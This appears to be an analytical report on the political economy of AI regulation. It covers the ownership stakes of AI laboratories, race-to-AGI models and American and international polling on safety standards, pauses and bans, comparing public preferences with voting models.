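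Anthropic disclosed its ownership in late 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Its seven founders hold about 240 million shares each, or together about 10% of the roughly 16.9 billion shares the filing implies. Free Press Journal's *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth* values each stake at $27 billion to $29 billion if the company lists at $2 trillion. The founders have pledged to give 80% of their holdings to philanthropic causes, though the pledges aren't legally binding. Separately, the company has moved 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Amazon and Google will each own more than 5%, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*.

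Buying shares will give the public a claim on Anthropic's profits but little control. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the founders' joint company will have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a separate trust will choose a majority of the board. The owners' share in the example depends only on who gets the profits, because a shareholder with no say over the company still loses money if a strict limit cuts the value of her shares.

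A public share sale could therefore make voters more lenient if the typical voter bought shares, but in the United States she probably wouldn't buy many. The richest 10% own 93% of all equities, according to Gardels's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*. OpenAI filed for a public share sale in June 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that AI should be broadly distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). A public sale would mostly spread ownership among people who already own shares.

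Pension funds soften this somewhat. They hold shares in Microsoft, Amazon and Google for many people who own no shares directly, so a teacher with a pension may have a small indirect stake in both laboratories. No good estimate exists of how much of the laboratories' value reaches the median household this way, but the teacher's stake is probably small compared with her wages. If AI threatened her job, her pension would be a weak reason to vote for more AI.

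### People who gain without owning

Most of those who benefit from AI today own none of it. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note that ChatGPT has more than 900 million users and put OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 at a little over $13 billion, which is about $14 a user. Someone who would rather pay $100 a year than lose the service, but pays $14, keeps most of its value.

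Goldstein and Salib also observe that the frontier companies run at a significant loss. The owners' share is therefore negative when measured by current profits, and investors are covering part of the cost of serving users. The founders' billions come from the profits that investors expect later.

How large the owners' share seems to a voter depends on how far ahead she looks. If she thinks about the free chatbot she uses today, their share seems small and she has a good deal to lose from a strict limit. It seems very large if she expects AI to do her job in five years and her wages to become profit for the owners. Gardels cites Bank of America Institute analysts who found that recent productivity gains had gone into corporate profits while labour income fell as a share of American GDP.

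*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* describes the extreme case, in which the economy grows quickly, jobs disappear and a small elite gets rich. It argues that voters would be furious at being shut out of the boom and might prevent it from happening. This case corresponds to an owners' share of 60% or more in the illustration, where the majority votes for a ban. The forecast is untested, though, and voters who felt shut out might instead demand a share of the money.

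Nobody has measured s for frontier AI, and today's figure would be a poor predictor of its future value, which will depend largely on whether competition keeps prices down.

### Do the laboratories have market power?

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman think AI has features of a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. Goldstein and Salib summarize this argument before disputing it. Training a model is expensive (GPT-4 cost OpenAI more than $100 million), but answering one more question is cheap, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest average cost. More users also supply more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. Only three or four companies build the best models.

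Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small enough, compared with the market, to leave room for several firms. Their rough figures for a model like GPT-5 are $1 billion to train it, $5 billion to run it for its users and more than $10 billion in revenue. Catching up is also much cheaper than leading, because the cost of training a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, which was far better than GPT-4. Critics object that this figure leaves out the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib answer that others can now copy the result without repeating the research.

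They also doubt that user data still gives the leader much advantage. Laboratories now improve their models mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, so engineers who can build good problems matter more than a large collection of user conversations. In 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the key invention behind today's language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic later overtook it.

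Falling prices give their case some support. OpenAI charged $10 for a million input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) with o3, and $1.25 with the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025. But the companies are losing money, and a firm that hoped to dominate the market later would also charge low prices now to win customers. Investors who value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion or more evidently expect large profits.

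Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI companies have huge revenues, very thin margins and no monopoly power, and on balance reduce wealth inequality. Owners would then receive a small share of the gain and users most of it, so a majority would choose a limit close to the optimum. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis. If the laboratories compete fiercely but their suppliers don't, the suppliers' shareholders may collect the profits instead, and the typical voter would be no better off.

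The two sides disagree about whether frontier firms can keep prices high when rivals are six months behind, not really about how many firms are at the frontier. A six-month lead may matter little to a customer using a model to draft a contract, but it may matter a great deal if the danger comes from the newest and most capable model.

### Proposals to give voters a share

Gardels reports that Democrats, Republicans and the companies themselves now favour some kind of public stake in AI. Bernie Sanders proposes a one-time levy of 50% of the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The stock would go into a fund that pays Americans directly, and the government would get votes and board seats it could use to block harmful decisions. Altman met Sanders and agreed with the general idea but thought 50% was too extreme. He proposes a 2.5% tax, payable in shares, on companies above a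 certain market value. Anthropic has also called for a national fund with stakes in AI.

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, supports a public wealth fund but opposes direct government ownership of AI companies. He suggests people's accounts hold index or mutual funds. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, wants families to own the shares themselves. President Trump has said he finds public ownership interesting. Senator Elizabeth Warren would raise taxes instead, starting with one on large data centres, and spend the money on health care, education and unemployment insurance.

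The illustration shows roughly how the size of the stake would matter. Suppose the owners' share starts at 60%, so the majority wants a ban, which is a level of 0. Sanders's levy would halve their share to 30%, and the majority would then choose a level of 0.43. A single 2.5% levy would raise the majority's choice only to 0.04, while the same levy every year for a decade would raise it to about 0.25.

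The form of the payment also affects which limit a voter prefers. A fixed sum wouldn't change her preference, because she would get the same amount at any level of development. Shares in AI companies would move her towards a looser limit, because they would be worth less if a strict one cut profits. Cruz's index funds would have a weaker effect, because most companies in a broad index don't build AI. Warren's tax would raise more money as the data centres grew, which would give people who rely on the services it funds some interest in that growth.

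The last column of the table helps explain why the companies might propose such funds themselves. Owners who start with half of the benefit take 18. If they give up a fifth of their claim, their share drops to 40%, the majority loosens the limit and they take 22. They would not willingly go down to 20%, where society would be better off but they would take only 15. Altman's response to Sanders fits this pattern, but it is weak evidence because most people would object to losing half their company anyway.

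All of this assumes that voters respond to a stake as the formula predicts. No published survey appears to have tested directly whether a promised share of AI profits makes people accept looser limits. In Sonin's voting model, from *When the Middle Class Undermines Progress*, people who don't know how AI will affect them may oppose AI-friendly rules for fear of losing out. More detailed information can also reduce support, presumably because some people then learn that they will lose. An annual dividend might do little to win over someone who expects to lose her salary.

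### Why more firms can mean more danger

So far, the harm at each level of development has not depended on who develops the AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) drops that assumption. It models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which delays arrival but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hits everyone.

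They find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed. A much simpler race than theirs shows why. Suppose each firm spends a fraction f of its resources on speed, its chance of winning is proportional to that spending, and the winner causes a catastrophe with probability f. If one of n equal firms spends 1% more on speed, its chance of winning rises by only (1 − 1/n)%, because its own spending is part of the total. Its chance of a safe outcome if it wins falls by f/(1 − f)%. The firm stops adding speed when these two percentages are equal, which happens when f is about 33% with two firms, 40% with three and 47% with ten. A single firm has no rival to beat and can spend almost everything on safety.

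The Chicago model also has a critical market size, a number of firms below which reaching AGI is worth the risk to them. Above that number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Wioletta Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

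For example, suppose whoever builds AGI has an even chance of gaining 10 or causing a disaster in which every firm loses 20. Building it is worth −5 on average. But if a rival will build it anyway, a firm that stays out faces the same chance of disaster and no chance of the gain, so staying out is worth −10. The firm therefore joins the race, and its rivals reason the same way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result from a model of investment under uncertainty and calls the range of conditions where it holds the "suicide region".

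In this situation, the firms would benefit from a limit that applied to all of them. In the 100-person example, by contrast, owners want almost no limit, and a strict one only takes money from them. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, the paper's first author, points out that AI companies calling for regulation may want relief from the pressure to keep up with rivals. A majority that votes for a stricter limit than the market would produce may therefore be helping the owners.

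### What slows the race?

In the Chicago model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical market size. Extra resources increase the risk when there are many firms, but can reduce it when there are few, because each firm can then do more safety work alongside its research. A limit on computing could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry and increase it in one with two or three firms. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

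This advice conflicts with the usual remedy for market power, which is to break up the dominant laboratory. A breakup could lower prices and leave more of the gain with users, bringing the majority's limit closer to the optimum, but it would also put more firms in the race. A merger would have the opposite effects, unless the public owned a large part of the merged company.

The model allows for two other policies. A public AI project that put safety first could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. A firm could also credibly commit to going slowly, and its competitors should then slow down too.

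Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about one firm acting alone. His model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. He distinguishes two reasons why laboratories go too fast. Each laboratory wants the prize for arriving first, and each counts only its own share of the losses a catastrophe would cause them all.

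Let V be the reduction in danger from one more month of delay. (Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).) Laboratories that share a common rule and care about their joint payoff keep slowing down until V falls to r, the monthly rate at which they discount the future. N laboratories that race each other stop slowing down much earlier, when

V = N·r + κ(N − 1)π

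Here κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the part of the industry's total payoff that goes to the winner as a prize. The term N·r arises because each laboratory ignores the others' losses, and the rest of the expression comes from the contest for the prize. With Gan's values, a single laboratory accepts another month of delay if that month reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. The threshold is 0.05 with two laboratories, 0.083 with three and 0.125 with five.

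In Gan's main scenario, three racing laboratories put half of their computing into research and get through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk to about 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not evidence of how dangerous AI is. His comparison of the two causes is more informative, although it also depends on the inputs. Removing the contest closes between 39% and 91% of the gap in risk, depending on whether he removes it before or after the other cause. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the range is 20% to 69%.

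Safety standards do much less than a speed limit in this model. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing on safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk under racing from 75% to about 54%. A single laboratory that adopts the slow pace achieves only part of what a speed limit for all would, because its rivals slow down only partly. Complete openness would work as well as the speed limit, because if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger that its own research added. But real releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach competitors abroad.

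Sharing the profits could slow the race too, depending on how it is done. When Gan cuts the prize from half of the industry's payoff to a quarter, racing laboratories reduce their research from 50% of computing to about 8%, and the risk falls to 49%. A windfall clause, under which a firm promises to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, would shrink the prize in this way. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studied the idea in an earlier race model, in which each firm's cuts to safety encourage its rivals to cut theirs. Sanders's levy would not slow the race in Gan's model, because it takes half of both the winner's and the losers' payoffs and so leaves the relative value of coming first unchanged.

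These results all rest on the assumption that arriving first is very valuable. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can also lead a firm to hold its product back to learn from its rivals' mistakes, and then too few firms enter the market. But they also find that a strong first-mover advantage leads to premature release, especially when the firms' systems are similar and so likely to fail in similar ways.

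### A monopolist may already hold back

James Buchanan argued in 1969 that Pigou's tax, which charges firms for the full harm they cause, works if the firms are competitive but may reduce output too far if the firm is a monopolist. A monopolist already produces less than competitive firms would, because selling less lets it charge more.

The 100-person example shows how this can happen. Suppose AI costs nothing to run, so competing firms would give it away and development would rise to 1. A tax of 80 per unit, equal to the harm, would reduce development to the optimum of 0.6. An untaxed monopolist would choose 0.5 because that maximises its revenue, and the net value would be 35, almost the best possible. If the government taxed the monopolist at 80, the monopolist would cut development to 0.3 and the net value would fall to 27.

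The non-owner majority would vote for a ban, which is worse than the tax, even though the monopolist has already brought development close to the social optimum. With development at 0.5, the monopolist's owners collect 50 of the total benefit of 75, or two-thirds. Users keep 25 and the public suffers harm of 40, so non-owners are worse off than they would be without AI. A ceiling below 0.5 would not help them, because the monopolist would charge more for the AI that was still allowed.

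Buchanan's argument applies best to harms that grow with sales, such as pollution from powering data centres. It is less relevant to the dangers of training, because a laboratory can charge high prices for its current model, serve fewer customers and use the spare computing capacity to train the next one faster.

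## What limits do people say they want?

In the models so far, a voter's favourite limit depends on how much harm she expects from AI and how much she would lose if the government restricted it. Pollsters have asked Americans about both, and in 2026 several also asked them to choose between specific limits. Large majorities want AI companies to meet compulsory safety standards and to slow down. Far fewer would choose a ban over standards.

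### Worse for society than for me

In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% of Americans said AI is bad for society and 42% said it is good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. They were almost evenly split on AI's effect on them personally, with 50% saying good and 49% bad.

At least 7% of the public must therefore think that AI is good for them but bad for society, as people would if they benefited from an activity with external costs. The even split also suggests that about half of the public would lose something under a strict limit. In Alesina and Passarelli's model, people who would lose nothing from a ban vote for one, so these answers are a reason to expect voters to choose a milder limit.

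The harms people fear most are fairly ordinary. In the same poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 54% that it would increase economic inequality. A third saw a high risk of human extinction.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The poll interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September 2026, as the Korean journalist 최 reported in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*. The 73% total doesn't contradict the third who called the risk high, because a person can be concerned about a risk that she thinks is small.

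Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or about AI agents doing harm by themselves. 52% chose humans using AI, and 33% chose AI agents. This matters for choosing a limit, because a review before release can keep a dangerous tool away from criminals but doesn't prevent accidents during testing.

Most people think the government has done too little about any of this. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% held this view, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Most people in both parties still thought so in the October poll, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*.

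### Too fast, and for how long?

The AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Of these, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27% thought the pace was about right (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

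A poll of 1,502 registered voters earlier that month found a smaller share, about half, who thought AI was moving too fast. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that it was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, who had lost a race for Congress in New York after becoming a target of the AI industry. (The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about.)

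*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast in 2023. Blue Rose Research (2026), which surveyed 6,594 people online, found 57% in March 2026. Much of that rise disappears if people without an opinion are left out, because their share fell over the same period.

| Survey | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
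|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% | 60% |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% | 67% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | about 1% | 65% |

Polls by three pollsters with different methods can't establish a trend, and results can differ more within a single year than between years. In 2023, 72% of voters in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In another poll that year, by the London firm Public First, only 33% chose to slow down, 39% to continue at about the same pace and 11% to speed up, according to a round-up of surveys by AI Impacts.

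Quinnipiac gives a better measure because it has asked the same question more than once. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%. Pessimism therefore rose quickly in the year to March and then barely changed, even though the Hugging Face break-in happened in between.

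### Slow down or stop?

People who want AI to move more slowly could support almost any limit. Quinnipiac's September poll gave respondents four more specific choices for what American AI companies should do. Of those polled, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down for the same purpose. Only 14% chose the current pace and 5% a faster one, according to the Arabic-language news site El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

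These four options lie on a single scale, so if preferences are single-peaked, Black's theorem implies that the median respondent's choice, slowing down, would beat each of the other three in a head-to-head vote, making it the Condorcet winner. Slowing down would beat stopping by 66% to 30% and the current pace by 77% to 19%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly concluded from its own September poll that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

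A pause looks more popular when a poll leaves out the middle option of slowing down. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. This is roughly what one would expect from Quinnipiac's figures, in which 30% would stop AI and 47% would slow it down. If everyone in the first group chose a pause, support would reach 48% with only about 18 of the 47 points from the second.

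The share who want to stop AI is also close to the third of Americans who see a high risk of extinction. That would fit Jones's model, in which a risk of about 5% can be enough for a voter to want a ban, since people who call the risk "high" presumably put it above that. But the two figures come from different polls, and the people who fear extinction may not be the ones who would stop AI. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while 48% wanted a pause.

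### Standards, tests and an off switch

Safety standards have much broader support than a pause. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. In July, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89% favoured independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 80% favoured letting the federal government block risky systems.

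The most detailed questions come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The institute recruited them from online panels that anyone can join and reports a margin of error of 4.2 points.

| Limit | Survey | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | Quinnipiac, September | 86% | 9% |
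| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | AI Policy Institute, June | 86% | 6% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can demonstrate control | AI Policy Institute, June | 82% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | AI Policy Institute, June | 71% | 13% |
| Required government review, not voluntary review | AI Policy Institute, June | 65% | 22% |
| A pause, not continued development | Politico, September | 48% | 31% |
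| A temporary ban on more powerful systems, not standards | AI Policy Institute, June | 21% | 66% |

Support for a limit falls when the question also offers a competing policy. People can easily agree with an off switch when their only other option is to disagree. When the choice is between required and voluntary review, people who want some review can pick the weaker, voluntary version.

The condition on smarter-than-human AI could be the strictest limit in the table, because it would amount to a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, if no company could demonstrate control. Many of the 82% who agreed with it must also have preferred standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's. Those answers are consistent if voters accept further progress under safety rules up to some point and want proof of control beyond it. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed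 in September 2026 goes further than the survey statement and would ban the development of superintelligence outright.

Voters agree much less about who should write the rules. Gallup found that 97% of Americans think AI safety should be subject to rules, but 54% want the government to create them and 53% want companies to work together on a shared set (people could evidently choose both). In the May poll of 1,002 registered voters by Fox News (2026), 54% thought the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, and 51% thought the federal government should. When the AI Policy Institute made people choose, 62% chose government-led standards and 24% chose company-led ones.

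Distrust of the industry may explain why people prefer government when they have to pick one. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Verasight's, 43% thought industry-drafted regulations were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

### Three policies, two at a time

Three of the AI Policy Institute's questions are especially useful for comparing opinion with the voting models because they pit the same three policies against each other in pairs, as Condorcet's method requires.

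Under "mandatory standards", companies would have to add safety and security measures to their most advanced models, including protections to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and to stop the AI from escaping human control. Under "no regulation", users alone would be responsible for anything illegal they did with AI. The "ban" would prohibit systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, which is closer to what this report calls a pause.

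| Choice | Winner | Loser | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | No regulation, 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | Standards, 66% | Ban, 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% | 20% |

Standards beat both the ban and no regulation head-to-head, so they are the Condorcet winner. Even if everyone who was unsure had sided against them, standards would still have beaten the ban by 66% to 34% and no regulation by 78% to 22%. The ban also beats no regulation, so there is no cycle of the kind that arises when some voters rank a half-measure last.

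For most of the 63% who chose a ban over no regulation, the ban was a second choice. If preferences are single-peaked on a scale from no regulation through standards to a ban, only the 21% who chose a ban over standards have it as their favourite, and another 42% prefer standards but would take a ban over no regulation. The institute also interprets the result as more a rejection of no regulation than a call for prohibition.

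Politicians who decide which options reach a vote therefore have a lot of power over the outcome. If Congress blocked standards and left the public to choose between a ban and nothing, a majority would pick the ban. A company that fears a ban has reason to support standards, even ones it dislikes.

The survey found a similar pattern for data centres. Respondents preferred banning data centres locally to allowing them without AI rules, by 57% to 21%, but they preferred allowing them with safety rules to banning them, by 47% to 38%. The second result is much less secure than the national one, because the 15% who were unsure could have reversed it.

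### Do these answers show that majorities go too far?

The simplest version of the theory assumes that the typical voter loses nothing when training stops, so it predicts a ban. Only 21% of likely voters chose a ban over standards, which is strong evidence against that version. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that a majority would set too strict a limit, for two reasons.

The survey compared kinds of limits, not how strict they should be. "Standards" could mean a week of testing or a requirement that no company can meet. A rule that an AI model must never escape human control would work like a ban if nobody knew how to guarantee it. Alesina and Passarelli's majority errs in deciding how strict the ceiling should be, and none of the survey's three questions covered that decision. The questions also didn't include an amount of money that the respondent would lose.

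The other reason is that voters could have given the same answers whether or not their limit was too strict. For example, suppose standards would hold development at x = 0.5 in the society of 100 people, where x runs from 0 (a ban) to 1 (no limit). The table gives the net value of each policy to a typical voter and to society in two cases. In the first, owners take 40% of the benefit and the total harm is 80x, as before. In the second, everyone shares the benefit equally but the total harm is 120x.

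| | Standards | Ban | No regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners take 40%: typical voter | 0.05 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Owners take 40%: society | 35 | 0 | 20 |
| Greater harm: typical voter | 0.15 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Greater harm: society | 15 | 0 | −20 |

In both cases the typical voter ranks standards first, then a ban, then no regulation, as the respondents did. In the first case her favourite level is 0.33, which is much stricter than the social optimum of 0.6, and society would be better off with no regulation than with a ban, the reverse of her ranking. In the second her favourite level is 0.4, which is also the social optimum. Both majorities would answer the three questions identically, so we can't tell from the answers whether a majority wants limits that are too strict.

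Telling the two cases apart would require knowing how much harm voters expect and how much of the benefit they think goes to other people. The polls suggest that both matter, since a third of Americans see a high risk of extinction and more than half see a high risk of greater inequality.

The prediction that majorities prefer ceilings to taxes also remains open. People who chose standards over a ban or no limits were not offered a tax on computing, so their choice doesn't show that they would reject one.

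### Parties agree on rules more than on speed

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, but the gap depends heavily on the question.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI is bad for society (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| Pause AI development (Politico, by 2024 vote) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Protect the public before promoting innovation (Fox News) | 83% | 77% | 6 |
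| Standards over no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 82% | 77% | 5 |

Competition with China may explain part of this. Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were more likely than Democrats to call it highly important to grow the economy and compete with countries such as China. The United States could lose its lead if it slowed down, but not necessarily if it adopted a safety standard. Standards also beat a ban with at least 64% in each party, so the Condorcet winner would be the same if only Democrats or only Republicans voted.

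The parties differ more over working with other countries. In the Fox News poll, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while six in ten Republicans favored acting independently. The disagreement matters because some external costs cross borders, and an American law can't stop a foreign laboratory from imposing them.

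The polls seem to conflict on whether younger or older people worry more about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 70% of adults under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). Young adults were also more likely to call AI bad for society in the ABC, Post and Ipsos poll. But in the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over.

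Older people consistently want stricter regulation. Fox News found that 88% of voters aged 65 and over put protecting the public ahead of innovation, against 66% of those under 30. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, half of under-35s preferred required review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. According to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025), 91% of Baby Boomers in an earlier Axios Harris poll, from May 2025, agreed that companies should take AI creation slowly and "get it right the first time", as did 63% of Millennials and 74% of the younger Generation Z.

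Young people may dislike AI and still doubt that government rules would improve it, though these polls don't test that explanation. Whatever the cause, the age gap could affect the outcome of a vote. Older Americans turn out at higher rates, so the median voter is older than the median adult and probably wants a somewhat stricter limit.

### Seven countries and 14,239 people

Most of these questions cover one policy at a time. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

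Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or innovation, was written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and also rated both from 1 to 7. Because these three features varied at random, the difference between how often people chose safety proposals and how often they chose innovation proposals measures the effect of the aim itself.

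People preferred safety by 12 percentage points, or roughly 56% to 44%. That preference was about four times as large as the preference for governments over firms or for international over national rules, and it was similar in all three areas of use.

The 12 points understate how often people would choose safety over innovation in a direct vote. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't influence the choice. Without those pairs, the figures imply that people chose safety over innovation about 61% of the time. That is a clear majority, but much smaller than in the Fox News poll, where American voters put protecting the public ahead of innovation by 80% to 19%. Respondents in the experiment also had other features to weigh, and about four in ten failed a demanding attention check. Those who passed had slightly stronger preferences.

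Lundgren and Tallberg also asked whether AI requires regulation at all. The average answer was above the midpoint of 4 in every country, from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China. Support for particular designs varied more.

| Country | Safety or innovation? | Governments or firms? | International or national? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
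| United States | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety, less strongly | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety, less strongly | No clear preference | International |
| India | Leans to safety | No clear preference | International |
| China | Leans to safety | Governments | National |

When the results are weighted to match the population, the preference for safety narrowly misses statistical significance in both China (p = 0.072) and India, so differences of that size could fairly easily arise by chance. The Indian sample had few people with little education, so some of them count for as much as 17 average respondents, which makes the estimate less precise. Without the weights, the preference is significant in both countries.

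Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more value on growth driven by technology. Jones's model is consistent with this, since poorer people in it accept more risk for growth. But people in Brazil and South Africa, which are in the same income group as China, show a clearer preference for safety, so income can't be the whole explanation. China and India also have large AI industries, and their citizens may expect more of the gains to stay in the country.

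The differences between countries matter because AI's harms cross borders. American and Chinese developers lead the field, and the United States and China are the two countries where people show no preference for international rules. If majorities there set national limits, they have little reason to consider harm to Brazilians or Germans.

### Risk, self-interest and elites

The experiment gives some evidence on why people want strict limits. Respondents who saw AI as a risk to society had a much stronger preference for safety than those who saw it as an opportunity. So did people who found AI's consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them badly. Left-right ideology made no difference to the choice between proposals, and occupation made no significant difference to whether people thought AI needed regulation.

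This is more consistent with a majority that votes on the harm it expects than with one that ignores the owners' losses. It isn't proof, because people who already dislike AI for other reasons may report a higher risk. Self-interest could also help explain the finding about people who expect AI to affect them badly.

The comparison between elites and everyone else bears more directly on the owners' share. Lundgren and Tallberg define elites as highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs. Elites also preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than other people did. The theory would predict this, because elites are more likely to own shares and to benefit from AI at work. But they preferred governments to technology firms more strongly than others did, which is harder to explain if they were mainly protecting their investments.

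Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan the elite comparison in advance, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. They say their result is consistent with a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that compared the American public with AI experts. If the difference is real, the people who write and lobby over AI laws probably want somewhat looser limits than voters do, even though both groups put safety first.

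## How firm are those answers?

People can answer a poll in a few seconds without giving anything up. A campaign over an actual limit would last for months, and the people with the most to lose would spend money to change voters' minds. The majorities might shrink if the wording changed, if the limit involved trade-offs, or if voters heard a good case against it. Even if the majorities held, they might have little political effect, because people vote on other issues.

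### Who asked, and in what words

Safety standards were the Condorcet winner in the AI Policy Institute's paired questions, but the institute called its report *The AI Safety Majority*, and a sceptic may suspect that it worded the questions to produce that majority. The wording probably did increase support for mandatory standards, because their description mentioned biological weapons and AI escaping human control, and few people want those dangers left unaddressed.

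But few people oppose regulation outright, whichever pollster asks. In the institute's survey, 8% chose no regulation over standards, and in Quinnipiac's, 9% opposed independent standards. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 8.7% of adults wanted policymakers to do nothing. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked in June and July whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, 8% said too much.

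Support for regulation varies more. In the Annenberg survey, 68% said there is too little regulation and 22% said the amount is about right. The alternative to a new law is the present situation, so the 22% who are satisfied with it probably belong with the law's opponents. That makes the split about 68 to 30, compared with 78 to 8 in the institute's survey. When the institute offered a milder alternative, voluntary review of new models, respondents preferred required review by 65% to 22%. Roughly two-thirds therefore seems a better estimate of support for new limits than the figures above 80%.

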